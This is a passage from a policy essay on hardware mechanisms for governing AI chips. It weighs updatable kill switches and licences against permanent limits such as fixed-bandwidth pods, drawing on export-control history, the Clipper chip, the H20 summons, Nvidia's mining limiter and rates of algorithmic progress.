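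thedavidsj doesn't oppose every control. The essay accepts some export restrictions, along with rules that make cloud companies check who their customers are, and asks that people weigh severe measures against the harm they might do. Its own verdict is that severe control of compute is probably more dangerous than what it would prevent, but it gives no estimate of either danger. A cruder version appears in *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025), a blog post attacking a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that proposed ways to halt dangerous AI development. The post accepts that hardware kill switches and chip tracking are meant to reduce existential risk, and warns that the cure may be worse than the disease.

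### Bostrom on a system kept in reserve

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, contains some of the best material for this case, although he doesn't endorse it. Bostrom considers what would happen if a future invention let a few people, or even one, destroy a city or a civilisation. Policing would then have to be almost perfect. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which software would monitor around the clock. This would cost roughly $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

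Bostrom recognizes that a strong global authority would create a single point of failure. If a sufficiently harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way to live. He also considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. Quoting Sanchez's passage about the cameras, he calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism", meaning that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it for totalitarian rule.

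But he then defends the idea. A system of that size would take many years to build, while a threat might give only hours or days of warning, so waiting for a clear one could mean starting too late. Safeguards could require several independent parties to consent before the system did anything, much as flexHEG requires several signatures. A careful project begun in calm times might also pre-empt a worse one begun in a panic. He thinks the system's protection might justify building it even if it made tyranny more likely overall, but he doesn't decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

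His defence only partly applies to chips. The power he discusses would reach into every home, while a flexHEG authority would control specialised processors in data centres, which makes it less frightening but less useful against a lone attacker. The timing argument applies better, since new chips also take years to reach most data centres. Critics can answer that this delay is a protection, because a frightened government couldn't use the power until the chips were in place.

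### What Nvidia objects to

Nvidia's August 2025 post is the best-known refusal, but it doesn't take a side on whether rules should be fixed or updatable. One of its headings condemns "hard-coded, single-point controls", which sounds like a complaint about rules that nobody can change. But Nvidia objects just as strongly to switches that somebody can operate remotely, comparing them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case he decides the customer shouldn't be driving.

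What the post consistently requires is the user's consent. It approves of diagnostics, bug reports and timely patches, as long as the user knows about them and agrees. It also rejects the comparison with a phone's "remote wipe", because the phone's owner controls that feature. An optional update would pass this test, and an expiring ruleset would fail. A permanent cap that a government had forced into the hardware would fail as well. The post therefore gives no support to fixed-function mechanisms as a safer compromise. (Nvidia's later move to make some overseas customers run its tracking software sits awkwardly with the same test.)

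The post's main argument, about security, is that hackers could exploit a kill switch and that one flaw could affect every chip that carried it. Requiring several signatures protects against the theft of one key, but not against a bug in the guarantee processor, which would be present in every chip of that design. The post also lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles among the machines that use Nvidia's processors. This exaggerates what is at stake in proposals limited to data-centre AI chips, though hospitals and airports increasingly depend on data centres too.

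The post contains little about capture. Its argument concerns intruders, which would not include a government that came to hold the keys lawfully. Nvidia also had a strong commercial reason to publish the post. The company was trying to sell chips in China, whose government had just accused it of hiding the features that the post denies. The security argument could still be correct, but Nvidia would have had reason to make it even if it were wrong.

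O'Grady rejects a wider range of mechanisms, naming both renewable licences and fixed sets, which are pods whose chips can exchange data quickly only with one another. He warns that either could let attackers disable American chips and the systems around them. The danger is clear for licences, because an attacker who stopped the renewals would stop the chips. It is much harder to see how an attacker could disable a pod through its permanent limit on the speed of data exchange with outside chips, so his objection to fixed sets has to rest on their cost, manufacturing flaws and lost customers.

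### The H20 summons

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor risks in the company's H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export restrictions (Caixin, *CX Briefing*, 2025). The Trump administration had allowed sales to resume about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News.

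The regulator's statement, which TRT World (2025) reported in English, cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Neither would show that an H20 contained a working switch. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a means of remote access or control. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. But by mid-August, CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, was reporting that the authorities had also called in ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu to explain their reliance on the H20, and that media tied to the regulator recommended keeping the chip out of government and other sensitive work.

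Critics of chip controls take this episode as a preview of how foreign buyers would react. It shows that talk of a kill switch can cause trouble before anyone builds one, and that a manufacturer's denial may not settle the matter. It is weaker evidence about buyers in general, because the regulator belongs to a government that wants to replace American chips with Chinese ones, and the same media also made complaints unrelated to backdoors, calling the H20 technologically inferior and bad for the environment.

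The reactions of America's allies would be more informative. CSIS draws a parallel with the American F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have cancelled or reconsidered purchases of it, partly over concerns about US control through its software. Rising costs and a wish for independence also played a part, so the parallel suggests a commercial risk but doesn't show how large it is.

FlexHEG's designers could answer that China was objecting to a switch under American control, whereas their design would be open source and could give China its own key. Vipra doubts that this would be enough, because a country with monitored chips can't verify that the United States isn't also making unmonitored ones or keeping a secret backdoor. Citing research in international relations, Vipra argues that states need some trust before they can reach an agreement, and that a well-designed chip can't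 supply it. The summons is a particular problem for Dalrymple's idea of starting with a single American key and sharing control later, because in the first years a foreign buyer would own exactly the kind of chip that the Chinese regulator claimed to have found.

### The Clipper chip

Nvidia, CSIS, O'Grady and CGTN all compare today's proposals with the Clipper chip. The US National Security Agency introduced Clipper in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data. The government would keep a way to recover the keys, an arrangement called key escrow. Each message carried a "Law Enforcement Access Field", which officials could use to decrypt it.

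Clipper ran into technical trouble first. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in the access field. O'Grady describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor, but Blaze is better known for showing almost the reverse, that a user could forge the field and keep the encryption while shutting the government out. For AI chips, the equivalent would be an owner who escaped the rules while everybody else obeyed them. Aarne and Petrie fear that an approver that can secretly bypass the lock could do the same.

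Clipper also failed commercially. O'Grady writes that only one commercial phone included it, and that political support then disappeared. According to CSIS, European and Asian companies sold alternatives by promising privacy, and American firms lost business and reputation. With so few Clipper phones, much of that damage must have come from suspicion, as it did with the H20.

Experts had assured the public that the Clipper chip was safe, but an outsider found a flaw in it within about a year. A similar mechanism in every leading AI chip would probably have flaws too, which strengthens the case for being able to patch it.

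The commercial lesson of Clipper applies less well to AI chips. Customers who disliked Clipper could buy or write other encryption, but a company that needs the most advanced AI chips has very few suppliers. If Washington required controls in all of these chips, buyers might object but still buy them. That weakens CSIS's warning about lost customers, at least until rivals catch up, and makes Vipra's case for early resistance more urgent. Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, counts the "Crypto Wars", the wider fight over encryption that included Clipper, among the few occasions when modern states failed to lock a technology down.

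Clipper would also have let officials read private messages, a kind of access that flexHEG's designers want to rule out. A kill switch that couldn't be used to spy would avoid the main complaint against Clipper, but it could still do damage that Clipper couldn't, such as stopping a rival's data centre. Clipper failed before its phones were widely used, so it provides no evidence about what a later administration would have done with the keys.

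## The case for permanent single-purpose mechanisms

Someone can turn a chip's rules against its owner years later only if they can change the rules or withhold something the chip needs. Some limits allow neither. People who fear future key-holders could therefore take a middle position and support building only these limits into AI chips, rather than none. The relevant designs come mostly from work on export controls and treaties, so the argument that they would resist capture has to be pieced together from their details.

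### The fixed set

The leading example, the fixed set, grew out of American export policy. It is a pod of chips that exchange data quickly only with one another. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) recounts that in October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on selling AI chips abroad and asked for technical ideas that could limit the training of large models with dangerous capabilities. Chips with such limits might then become exempt. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND introduced the fixed set in a January 2024 report on mechanisms that might qualify.

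O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues later explained how a pod would protect its limit. A root of trust, a small protected part of the chip on which the rest of its security depends, guards the fast connections. The chips test themselves for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip on the network, and stop working if they find one.

The pod's slow link to the outside hinders large training runs while still allowing ordinary use. In a large training run, thousands of chips process different pieces of the data and must keep combining their results, which takes enormous bandwidth. Running a finished model also takes fast connections, but only among the chips that hold the model. Users' questions and the model's answers are small enough to cross a slow link. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests pods of about 128 chips, with outside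 links slow enough that large training takes perhaps 100 times longer, which would stretch a three-month run to 25 years.

Owners could get around the limit. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner wouldn't need to break into every chip, because a few compromised ones could carry averaged results from one pod to the next. The owner could also send data through the servers' ordinary processors, though this would be slower. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken the limit without any tampering.

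Some proposals still use this idea. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets among the features that might qualify a chip for looser export rules. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dividing declared data centres into pods during a coordinated slowdown. Each pod would have only the machines and outside bandwidth it needs to serve models up to a set size.

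### How a fixed set can turn out to be adjustable

A mechanism called a "fixed set" may still have a limit that someone can change. CNAS notes that others use this name for what it calls "bandwidth bottlenecking", but in its version the exporter can update the technical settings after sale. CNAS wants this so that policy can follow changes in AI development instead of being tied to one approach for a whole generation of hardware. If owners had to accept the updates, whoever captured the exporter could cut a pod from 128 chips to one.

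If a limit is written in firmware, whoever holds the manufacturer's signing key can still change it. A permanent limit would have to be in the chip's wiring or in memory that nobody can rewrite.

Chips also break, and if 5% failed each year, a 128-chip pod would have about 99 working chips after five years. O'Gara and colleagues ask whether there is a secure way to change which chips belong to a pod, so that the owner can replace the broken ones. Any such procedure needs someone to approve the replacements, and that person could refuse. A refusal would do harm only gradually, as chips failed, so the approver would have some power, but much less than someone issuing licences. The manufacturer could avoid giving anyone this power by including spares at the start or by leaving owners to replace whole pods, but both would cost more.

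Making a fixed limit more convenient can give someone discretion over it again. Loading a large model into a pod over a slow link takes a long time, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a physical switch that opens the fast connections periodically, for example once every 48 hours. The limit is still permanent if the switch runs on an unalterable timer, but if an inspector has to unlock it, the owner needs the inspector's consent.

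### A permanent limit on training compute

A second candidate is a cap on the number of operations in a training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes tamper-proof caps, possibly built into chips at manufacture, that halt a run before it exceeds its allowance. A governing body would set the threshold and certify the hardware. In a permanent version, the body would choose the threshold before manufacture and have no power over the chips afterwards.

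A single chip can count only its own work. If the designers want to stop runs above 10^26 operations and expect developers to use 100,000 chips, they might cap each chip at 10^21 operations per run. A developer with a million chips could then reach 10^27 while every chip stayed within its cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges a version of this weakness, in which a developer splits one large run into many smaller ones. The chip would also have to recognise a restarted model as part of the same run.

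A fixed pod avoids much of this, because a limit on how many chips can work together also limits how much computing they can do in a given time. A reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, is 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would do about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in a year and would need roughly sixty years to reach 10^26. Nobody has to count operations or decide what a run is. Faster chips would shorten that time, though, and the designers couldn't shrink the pods they had already sold.

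### What a captor would get

Suppose a faction takes over the agency responsible for chip policy five years after such pods go on sale. It can't shrink or stop them. In the adjustable version that O'Gara and colleagues also describe, chips periodically check the current cap and cut their connections if it has fallen, so the faction could lower the cap for a company it disliked. With fixed pods, the limit will never restrict an owner more than it does on the first day, and he can account for that before he buys.

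The faction would still have police and courts, and it could order manufacturers to put licences in the next generation of chips. But it would have to wait years for those chips to replace the old ones, and buyers who had the new designs inspected could find out about the licences in advance.

A fixed limit also has no key to steal and no key-holder to threaten. This protects it from people who want to loosen it as well as those who want to tighten it. A chip maker could not quietly unlock pods for a favoured customer after delivering them, however much the customer offered.

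A permanent design also needs only one full audit, because its circuit doesn't change. Independent engineers would have to examine every new version of an updatable ruleset, perhaps under pressure from an expiry date. Even with a permanent design, they would still have to check that the factory built the chips as designed. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) suggests taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. If someone had altered 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip.

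But the audit has to be very good, because flaws in a permanent mechanism can't be fixed later. In interviews for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), academics who specialise in hardware security said that chip companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to stress-test their products. Strengthening an AI chip's security may also mean delaying or replacing the whole chip, which gives the company a reason to hope that the auditors find nothing.

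A wired limit treats every owner of a limited chip equally, whether a ministry or an opposition newspaper. This advantage depends on who has to buy the limited chips, because the government that requires the limit may let its own laboratories buy chips without it. CNAS presents bandwidth limits partly as a way of selling advanced chips to "semitrusted" buyers, while trusted buyers would presumably get unrestricted ones. Someone then decides who is trusted, and a captor could use those decisions to favour friends. Governments already have this power over sales through export controls, however, and it doesn't affect chips that owners already have.

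A government may sincerely promise never to abuse a kill switch, but it can't make that promise for its successors. If the chips have no switch, the successors' intentions matter much less. Chips that can't be unlocked would also reassure treaty partners, because a rival couldn't secretly unlock them. Foreign buyers would still want proof that the manufacturer hadn't hidden a switch elsewhere in the chip, and the Chinese reaction to the H20 suggests that the manufacturer's word would not be enough.

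### Permanent circuits that need permission

A "fixed-function" mechanism doesn't necessarily have any of these advantages. Petrie, one of flexHEG's designers, proposes circuits that would never change but still give an outsider almost complete control over the chip.

His design scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across an AI chip. Each one controls some simple but essential piece of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works like this:

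1. When the chip is switched on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so it won't do its job.
2. The block generates a long random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops working again.

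A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so adding 10,000 blocks to an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, would increase its area by about 0.5%. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic they control, whereas attackers in computer security usually need to find only one weakness.

The public key used to check licences is built into the circuit, so no update can change it. The mechanism is therefore as permanent as any pod, but the owner depends on the authoriser for as long as he keeps the chip. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, long enough to outlast a network outage. An authoriser who stopped signing could shut down a data centre within a week or so. Because the allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, after a power cut the data centre could not restart until new licences arrived.

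Permanence makes some kinds of capture worse. If a key is stolen, the rightful authority might be able to replace it on chips with updatable rules. Nobody can replace the key on permanent chips already in use, so a thief could issue licences for as long as the chips lasted. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would never run again. Petrie recommends keeping backups, using separate keys for separate batches, and requiring several independent parties to act together to use a key. He doesn't address how the authoriser should decide whom to license, which a captor would want to control.

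Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes the firmware version of this idea, which might be ready within a year on chips that already have common security features. An attacker with physical access could defeat it more easily than a hardware version, but it would give the regulator the same power over honest owners.

CNAS says that licences don't imply a power to shut chips down remotely at will, and that it doesn't advocate one. This is right in a narrow sense, because an authoriser who wants to stop a chip has to wait for its current licence to run out. How much that protects the owner depends on the length of the licence. A ten-year licence would cover most of a chip's useful life, but one lasting a few days would leave the owner little time to respond.

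A mechanism therefore resists capture if its logic never changes and it never needs anyone's continuing consent. A hard-wired pod meets both conditions. Petrie's blocks do not, because they need continuing consent, and neither does CNAS's bandwidth limit, because it can be updated.

Even a mechanism that passes gives no assurance about the rest of the chip. An AI chip with a permanent pod would probably still have ordinary firmware that the manufacturer could update. A government that captured the manufacturer might have it sign a new version that required licences. If updates were optional, owners could decline to install it, but they would also miss the security fixes that came with it.

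### Flaws and wrong numbers

Making a mechanism permanent stops a captor from changing it, but also stops anyone from repairing it. In April 2018 the security researcher Kate Temkin and others disclosed a flaw in the boot code, the first code a device runs when it is switched on, of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor Nintendo used in its Switch games console. The code was in read-only memory, so no update could remove the flaw from the millions of consoles that people had already bought. Nintendo could fix it only in newly made consoles, and owners of the older ones could go on running unauthorised software, including pirated games.

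If a comparable flaw let owners escape a permanent limit on AI chips, that generation of chips would lose the safety benefit. If it made chips wrongly detect tampering and disable themselves, honest owners would lose expensive machines. Cryptography can also fail with age, and Ansari notes that when a method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the hardware must be replaced. Petrie would guard against this by building several kinds of block into each chip, some without cryptography.

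Simplicity is the most important quality of a permanent mechanism, and the case for permanence weakens as the mechanism takes on more functions. A pod whose outside links are physically slow has less to go wrong than one whose chips check each other's identities, because a fast connection that was never built can't have software bugs.

But a circuit that works perfectly can still enforce a bad rule. Ansari found no quantitative work on which bandwidth limits would prevent frontier training while still allowing legitimate scientific computing, so designers who had to choose a permanent limit today would be guessing. Lucid Computing mentions pods that could serve a model of about six trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. If each parameter takes one byte, the model would fill the memory of 75 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, and would fit in a pod of 128. A model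 twice as large would need 150, so a hospital couldn't run it on its old pod, even if everyone agreed that the model was harmless.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) rejects permanent limits on a chip's total performance for a related reason, which is that the limited chips would be no use to people who want to run frontier models. It also considers a complete shutdown too drastic, and prefers a chip that runs at full speed and slows down only when necessary. A well-sized pod partly answers the objection to permanent limits, because it restricts training models much more than using them. A chip that slows down only when necessary would fit the danger better, but somebody would have to decide when that was, and the middle position is meant to avoid creating that power.

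### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold millions of people processors that restricted one kind of use. In 2021 it added a limiter, called Lite Hash Rate, to its RTX 30 series of gaming graphics cards. Miners were buying up the cards to earn cryptocurrency by making vast numbers of guesses at the answer to a mathematical puzzle. The limiter slowed this guessing, and KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver* describes the aim as getting more cards to gamers. The RTX 3060 was the first card to have the limiter, according to Shacknews' *NVIDIA removes its Lite Hash Rate crypto limiter from RTX 30-series GPUs*. Nvidia then re-released several other models with it.

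Developers of mining software soon found ways around the restriction and eventually unlocked the cards completely, as Guru3D's *In the latest driver, NVIDIA removes the hashrate limiter* recounts. The limiter had to distinguish mining from everything else a graphics card does, and the miners had the cards and a strong financial reason to disguise their work. This is a bad sign for any permanent AI rule that depends on recognising a type of computation. It matters less for a pod, which slows all outside traffic whatever its purpose.

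In October 2022 Nvidia released new drivers that no longer activated the limiter. Drivers are the software that lets a computer operate its graphics card. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that a Reddit user had noticed the change, which the release notes didn't mention. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* compared the old and new drivers on one card and found that the rate rose from 75 million guesses a second to over 103 million.

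Nvidia's limiter wasn't permanent, because the company could lift it alone and without notice. TechPowerUp suspected that Nvidia lifted it to clear unsold stock. A company with unsold restricted AI chips might be tempted to do the same, which is a good reason to use a limit that the company can't change.

The timing, however, supports updatable rules. Ethereum, the most popular currency to mine on graphics cards, had just switched to a system that doesn't need mining, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* explains. The limiter had therefore lost its purpose about a year and a half after it appeared. Nvidia could remove it with a download, whereas a limit wired into the cards would have lasted as long as the cards did.

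## How quickly fixed rules would go out of date

Nvidia's mining limiter lost its purpose in about a year and a half. If permanent limits on AI chips went out of date that fast, designers would have to choose between rules that stop working and update keys that somebody might capture. They could do without the keys if the limits stayed useful for most of a chip's life. American export controls provide the best record of how such limits age, because officials have had to set exact thresholds for AI chips and then watch how the industry responded.

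### Four years of export thresholds

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, published the first thresholds on 7 October 2022 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). From 21 October, a chip needed a licence for sale to China if it met two conditions. Its raw speed had to reach a set level, and, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, or be programmable to do so.

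Under the rule's wording on programming, a limit that somebody could later lift in firmware didn't count. Within weeks, Nvidia had a compliant product. In November 2022 it was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with the links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and it told reporters that the chip could not be programmed to go faster. The H800 followed in March 2023, with links of 400 gigabytes a second, down from 900 on the H100. Both chips did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals. They are probably the nearest thing so far to AI chips permanently limited because of a government's rule.

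BIS soon decided that link speed was the wrong thing to limit. Its replacement rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023 and dropped the link-speed test, which had lasted just under thirteen months. The main measure became total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip now needed a licence at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if it packed that performance into a small enough area. The A800 and H800 both exceeded the new threshold.

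Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400 against nearly 16,000 for the H100. But the H20 could read its memory slightly faster than the H100, and memory speed matters a great deal for running trained models. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed in a filing that the government now required a licence for the H20 too, based on its memory and link bandwidth. The 2023 thresholds, which covered neither, had by then been in force for nearly seventeen months.

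| In force from | Technical test | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2022 | Raw speed, plus links of 600 GB/s or more | BIS replaced it after just under 13 months |
| 17 November 2023 | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with high density | Still in use in 2025; the rules of 2026 still count in TPP |
| 2 December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory, a fast type used beside AI chips | BIS added it about 12 months after the 2023 rule |
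| 15 January 2026 | For China, case-by-case review below a TPP of 21,000 and memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s | In force for 10 months when BIS added the next test |
| 19 November 2026 | Data centres giving Chinese and certain other companies access to more than 12 million TPP | New |

Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the December 2024 addition as a way to close potential loopholes. The January 2026 change, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), loosened the controls so that China could apply to buy chips like Nvidia's H200. It was as much a political reversal as a technical revision. The latest rule responds to cloud computing, and the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that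 companies can increasingly use advanced American chips without importing them, by renting time in other countries' data centres. Twelve million TPP (total processing performance) equals about 760 H100s.

So officials have made a substantial change roughly once a year. That rate overstates how quickly a good limit goes out of date, because the limit on link speed was a poor choice from the start, and better designers might have avoided it. The 4,800 threshold has worked much better. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) still gives it as the main test, and Aarne and Petrie say the 2023 revision covered the relevant chips so well that smuggling replaced legal workarounds. The H20 is evidence against their view, since it was both legal and useful.

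Export thresholds also differ from limits built into chips in who tries to get around them. A manufacturer can redesign its product to fall just under a threshold, whereas the owner of a limited chip has to work around what is already there. Manufacturers could use the same tactic, however, as soon as governments had to define which chips must contain a mechanism at all. Aarne and Petrie expect states to keep renegotiating that definition for as long as the system exists. Firmware updates can't replace those negotiations, because no update can stop a country with its own factories from making chips without the mechanism.

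### What better methods do to a training limit

Even a well-chosen limit on computation becomes looser over time as algorithmic efficiency improves, meaning that newer methods need less computation to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly 3 times a year. Its range of five to fourteen months corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed at about 4 times a year in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

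Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests a far higher figure. Scher asks how little computation later developers need to match a level of capability that others have already reached. This differs from progress at the frontier, partly because followers can train on text written by stronger models. Catch-up is the more relevant measure for a limit meant to keep a known dangerous ability out of reach. But it is also much harder to extrapolate, and nobody should assume that a rate of 60 times a year would continue for long.

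Suppose a chip permanently limits training runs to 10^26 operations. If training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a run at the limit still obeys the rule but achieves what 10^26 × *g*^*t* operations would have achieved at the start. If *g* is 3, a run at the limit after two years is equivalent to 9 × 10^26 operations at the start. If *g* is 6, it is equivalent to 36 × 10^26.

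A fixed limit on pod size would become less restrictive in the same way. A pod of 128 H100s would need about sixty years to perform 10^26 operations. If methods became 3 times as efficient each year, then after less than four years the same pod could achieve in twelve months what would have taken 10^26 operations when the owner bought it. If they became 6 times as efficient each year, this would happen after a little over two years.

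Designers could allow for this by starting with a stricter limit. To stay within today's equivalent of 10^26 operations for four years, they would have to divide that limit by 81 at 3 times a year, giving about 1.2 × 10^24. At 6 times a year, they would have to divide it by 1,296, giving a limit below 10^23, which would have blocked GPT-3, a model from 2020. Few governments would accept a limit that low, and few companies would buy the chips.

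A limit that changes on a schedule set at manufacture might be less painful than one that never changes. BIS has put such a schedule in law. Its January 2025 rule for chip factories, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, included a threshold of 30 billion transistors that was to rise in 2027 and again in 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory. A chip with a reliable clock could lower its own training limit every year on a schedule, and nobody would hold a key to change it. But the designers would still have to guess how fast the limit should fall. If they planned for a factor of 3 each year and the right factor was 6, the limit would be 16 times too loose after four years.

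*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) finds that most of the past gain it could account for came from the switch to the transformer, the architecture of today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, and smaller models improved much more slowly. A strict cap would therefore deny developers some of the gains that appear only in very large runs. It might also slow the search for new methods, since researchers test their ideas on large clusters. The figure of 3 times a year reflects progress without caps, so the rate under a cap could be lower, and a permanent limit could go out of date more slowly than that figure implies.

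### From training to use

A limit on training also rests on the assumption that a model's abilities depend mostly on how much computation went into making it. That was a reasonable approximation until developers built models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did better the longer it worked on a problem. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) had already described several techniques by which extra computation during inference, when a finished model is run, could make up for about ten times less computation in training. A company that stopped training just short of 10^26 operations could therefore recover some of the lost ability by using more computation each time it ran the model.

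Training has also come to include more inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that succeed. Producing the attempts takes a lot of computation, and separate groups of chips can do it with only modest connections between them. This weakens a rule that counts training operations, because the developer can describe much of the work as ordinary use. It also weakens the fixed pod, which relies on training needing fast links between all the chips.

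Counting every operation would close the gap, but it would also count ordinary use toward the training limit. At a useful rate of 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, 100,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so a data centre of that size would reach the limit every month just by answering customers' questions. A chip that enforces a training limit therefore has to distinguish training from use, and the difference is less clear now than it was in 2022. An update could revise the test, but chips with permanent rules would keep the old one.

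The November 2026 export rule largely avoids the problem by counting access to computing power, without separating training from use. It does exempt commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers and social media companies run, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Counting access works for a rule about which companies may rent chips, but it wouldn't work for one meant to apply to everyone while they keep using AI.

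### Can new chips do the updating?

Defenders of permanent limits can reasonably reply that AI hardware ages quickly, so each generation can be built with the limits that suit its time. Nobody would need to change the rules on old chips, because those chips would soon be a small part of the total.

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was multiplying by about 2.3 each year. At that rate, the chips in use today would provide 19% of the total after two years and 8% after three, even if none of them failed. Epoch's early 2026 estimate, which also covers other major chip designers, puts the multiple at about 3.3, which would reduce those shares to 9% and 3%.

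The old chips still matter despite these small shares. Their shares have fallen because the total has grown. There are as many of these chips as before, and better methods have made each one more useful.

| Years from now | Share of total at 2.3× a year | Share of total at 3.3× a year | Work today's chips can do, if methods improve 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 19% | 9% | 9 times as much |
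| 3 | 8% | 3% | 27 times as much |

If 5% of the chips failed each year, the last figure would still be about 23.

The H800 shows how this can happen. BIS stopped its sale to China in 2023. A year later the Chinese company DeepSeek reported, in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), that it had trained a leading model on 2,048 of them in about two months, using 2.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek had designed the training around the H800's slow links to other chips. Although the H800 was by then a shrinking part of the world's computing power, it had become much more dangerous to American policy than when Nvidia sold it.

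Whether the share or the absolute amount matters depends on the danger. If the worry is that one state will pull far ahead of its rivals, the share matters, and replacing old chips with new ones achieves much of what an update would. The absolute amount matters if the worry is that somebody will train a model able to help design a pathogen, because other people having ten times as many chips would do little to prevent that.

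Aarne and Petrie are more hopeful about efficiency gains. They argue that these gains also help the developers with the most computing power, who should stay ahead and can use their better models to build defences. It may therefore be enough to govern the most advanced models at any given time, without trying to suppress any ability forever. This is plausible for hacking, where a stronger model can find and repair flaws first, but less plausible where the defence is a vaccine that people have to manufacture. The argument also fits badly with a universal permanent cap. Every developer would face the same limit on model size, so those with more computing power could stay ahead only by running their models more. A rule that governs the most advanced models would also have to be updated as those models improve.

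Turnover works much better for loosening rules than for tightening them. If a limit proves too strict, the manufacturer can sell chips with a higher one, and owners who need them will buy them. But owners have good reason to keep old chips whose limit proves too loose, and the second-hand price would probably rise, so governments would have to collect them. Aarne and Petrie suggest something similar for chips made before flexHEG, with a census from manufacturers' records and then a recall of some fraction to add the new hardware. They think a census could reach most chips easily, since a few multinational companies hold the great majority in large data centres. Replacing permanent chips this way would be slow and expensive, but it would leave no one with a standing power to change the rules.

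The manufacturer also has to design the new chips before anyone can buy them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports the argument that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years, while one estimate is that a location check could be switched on through firmware in as little as six months. If designers set a limit of 10^26 and the chip took three years to reach customers, then at 3 times a year the limit would be 27 times looser in effect by the first sale. The older chips would then take roughly another three to four years to lose their importance, on Petrie and Aarne's figures.

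### Keeping the number out of the chip

Much of the difficulty comes from putting the limit inside the chip. A permanent meter that counts operations and signs the total contains no limit that could go out of date. The limit can be set by law instead, and legislators can change it without touching the hardware. The European Union's AI Act already works somewhat like this. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, and it lets the European Commission amend the threshold as technology changes.

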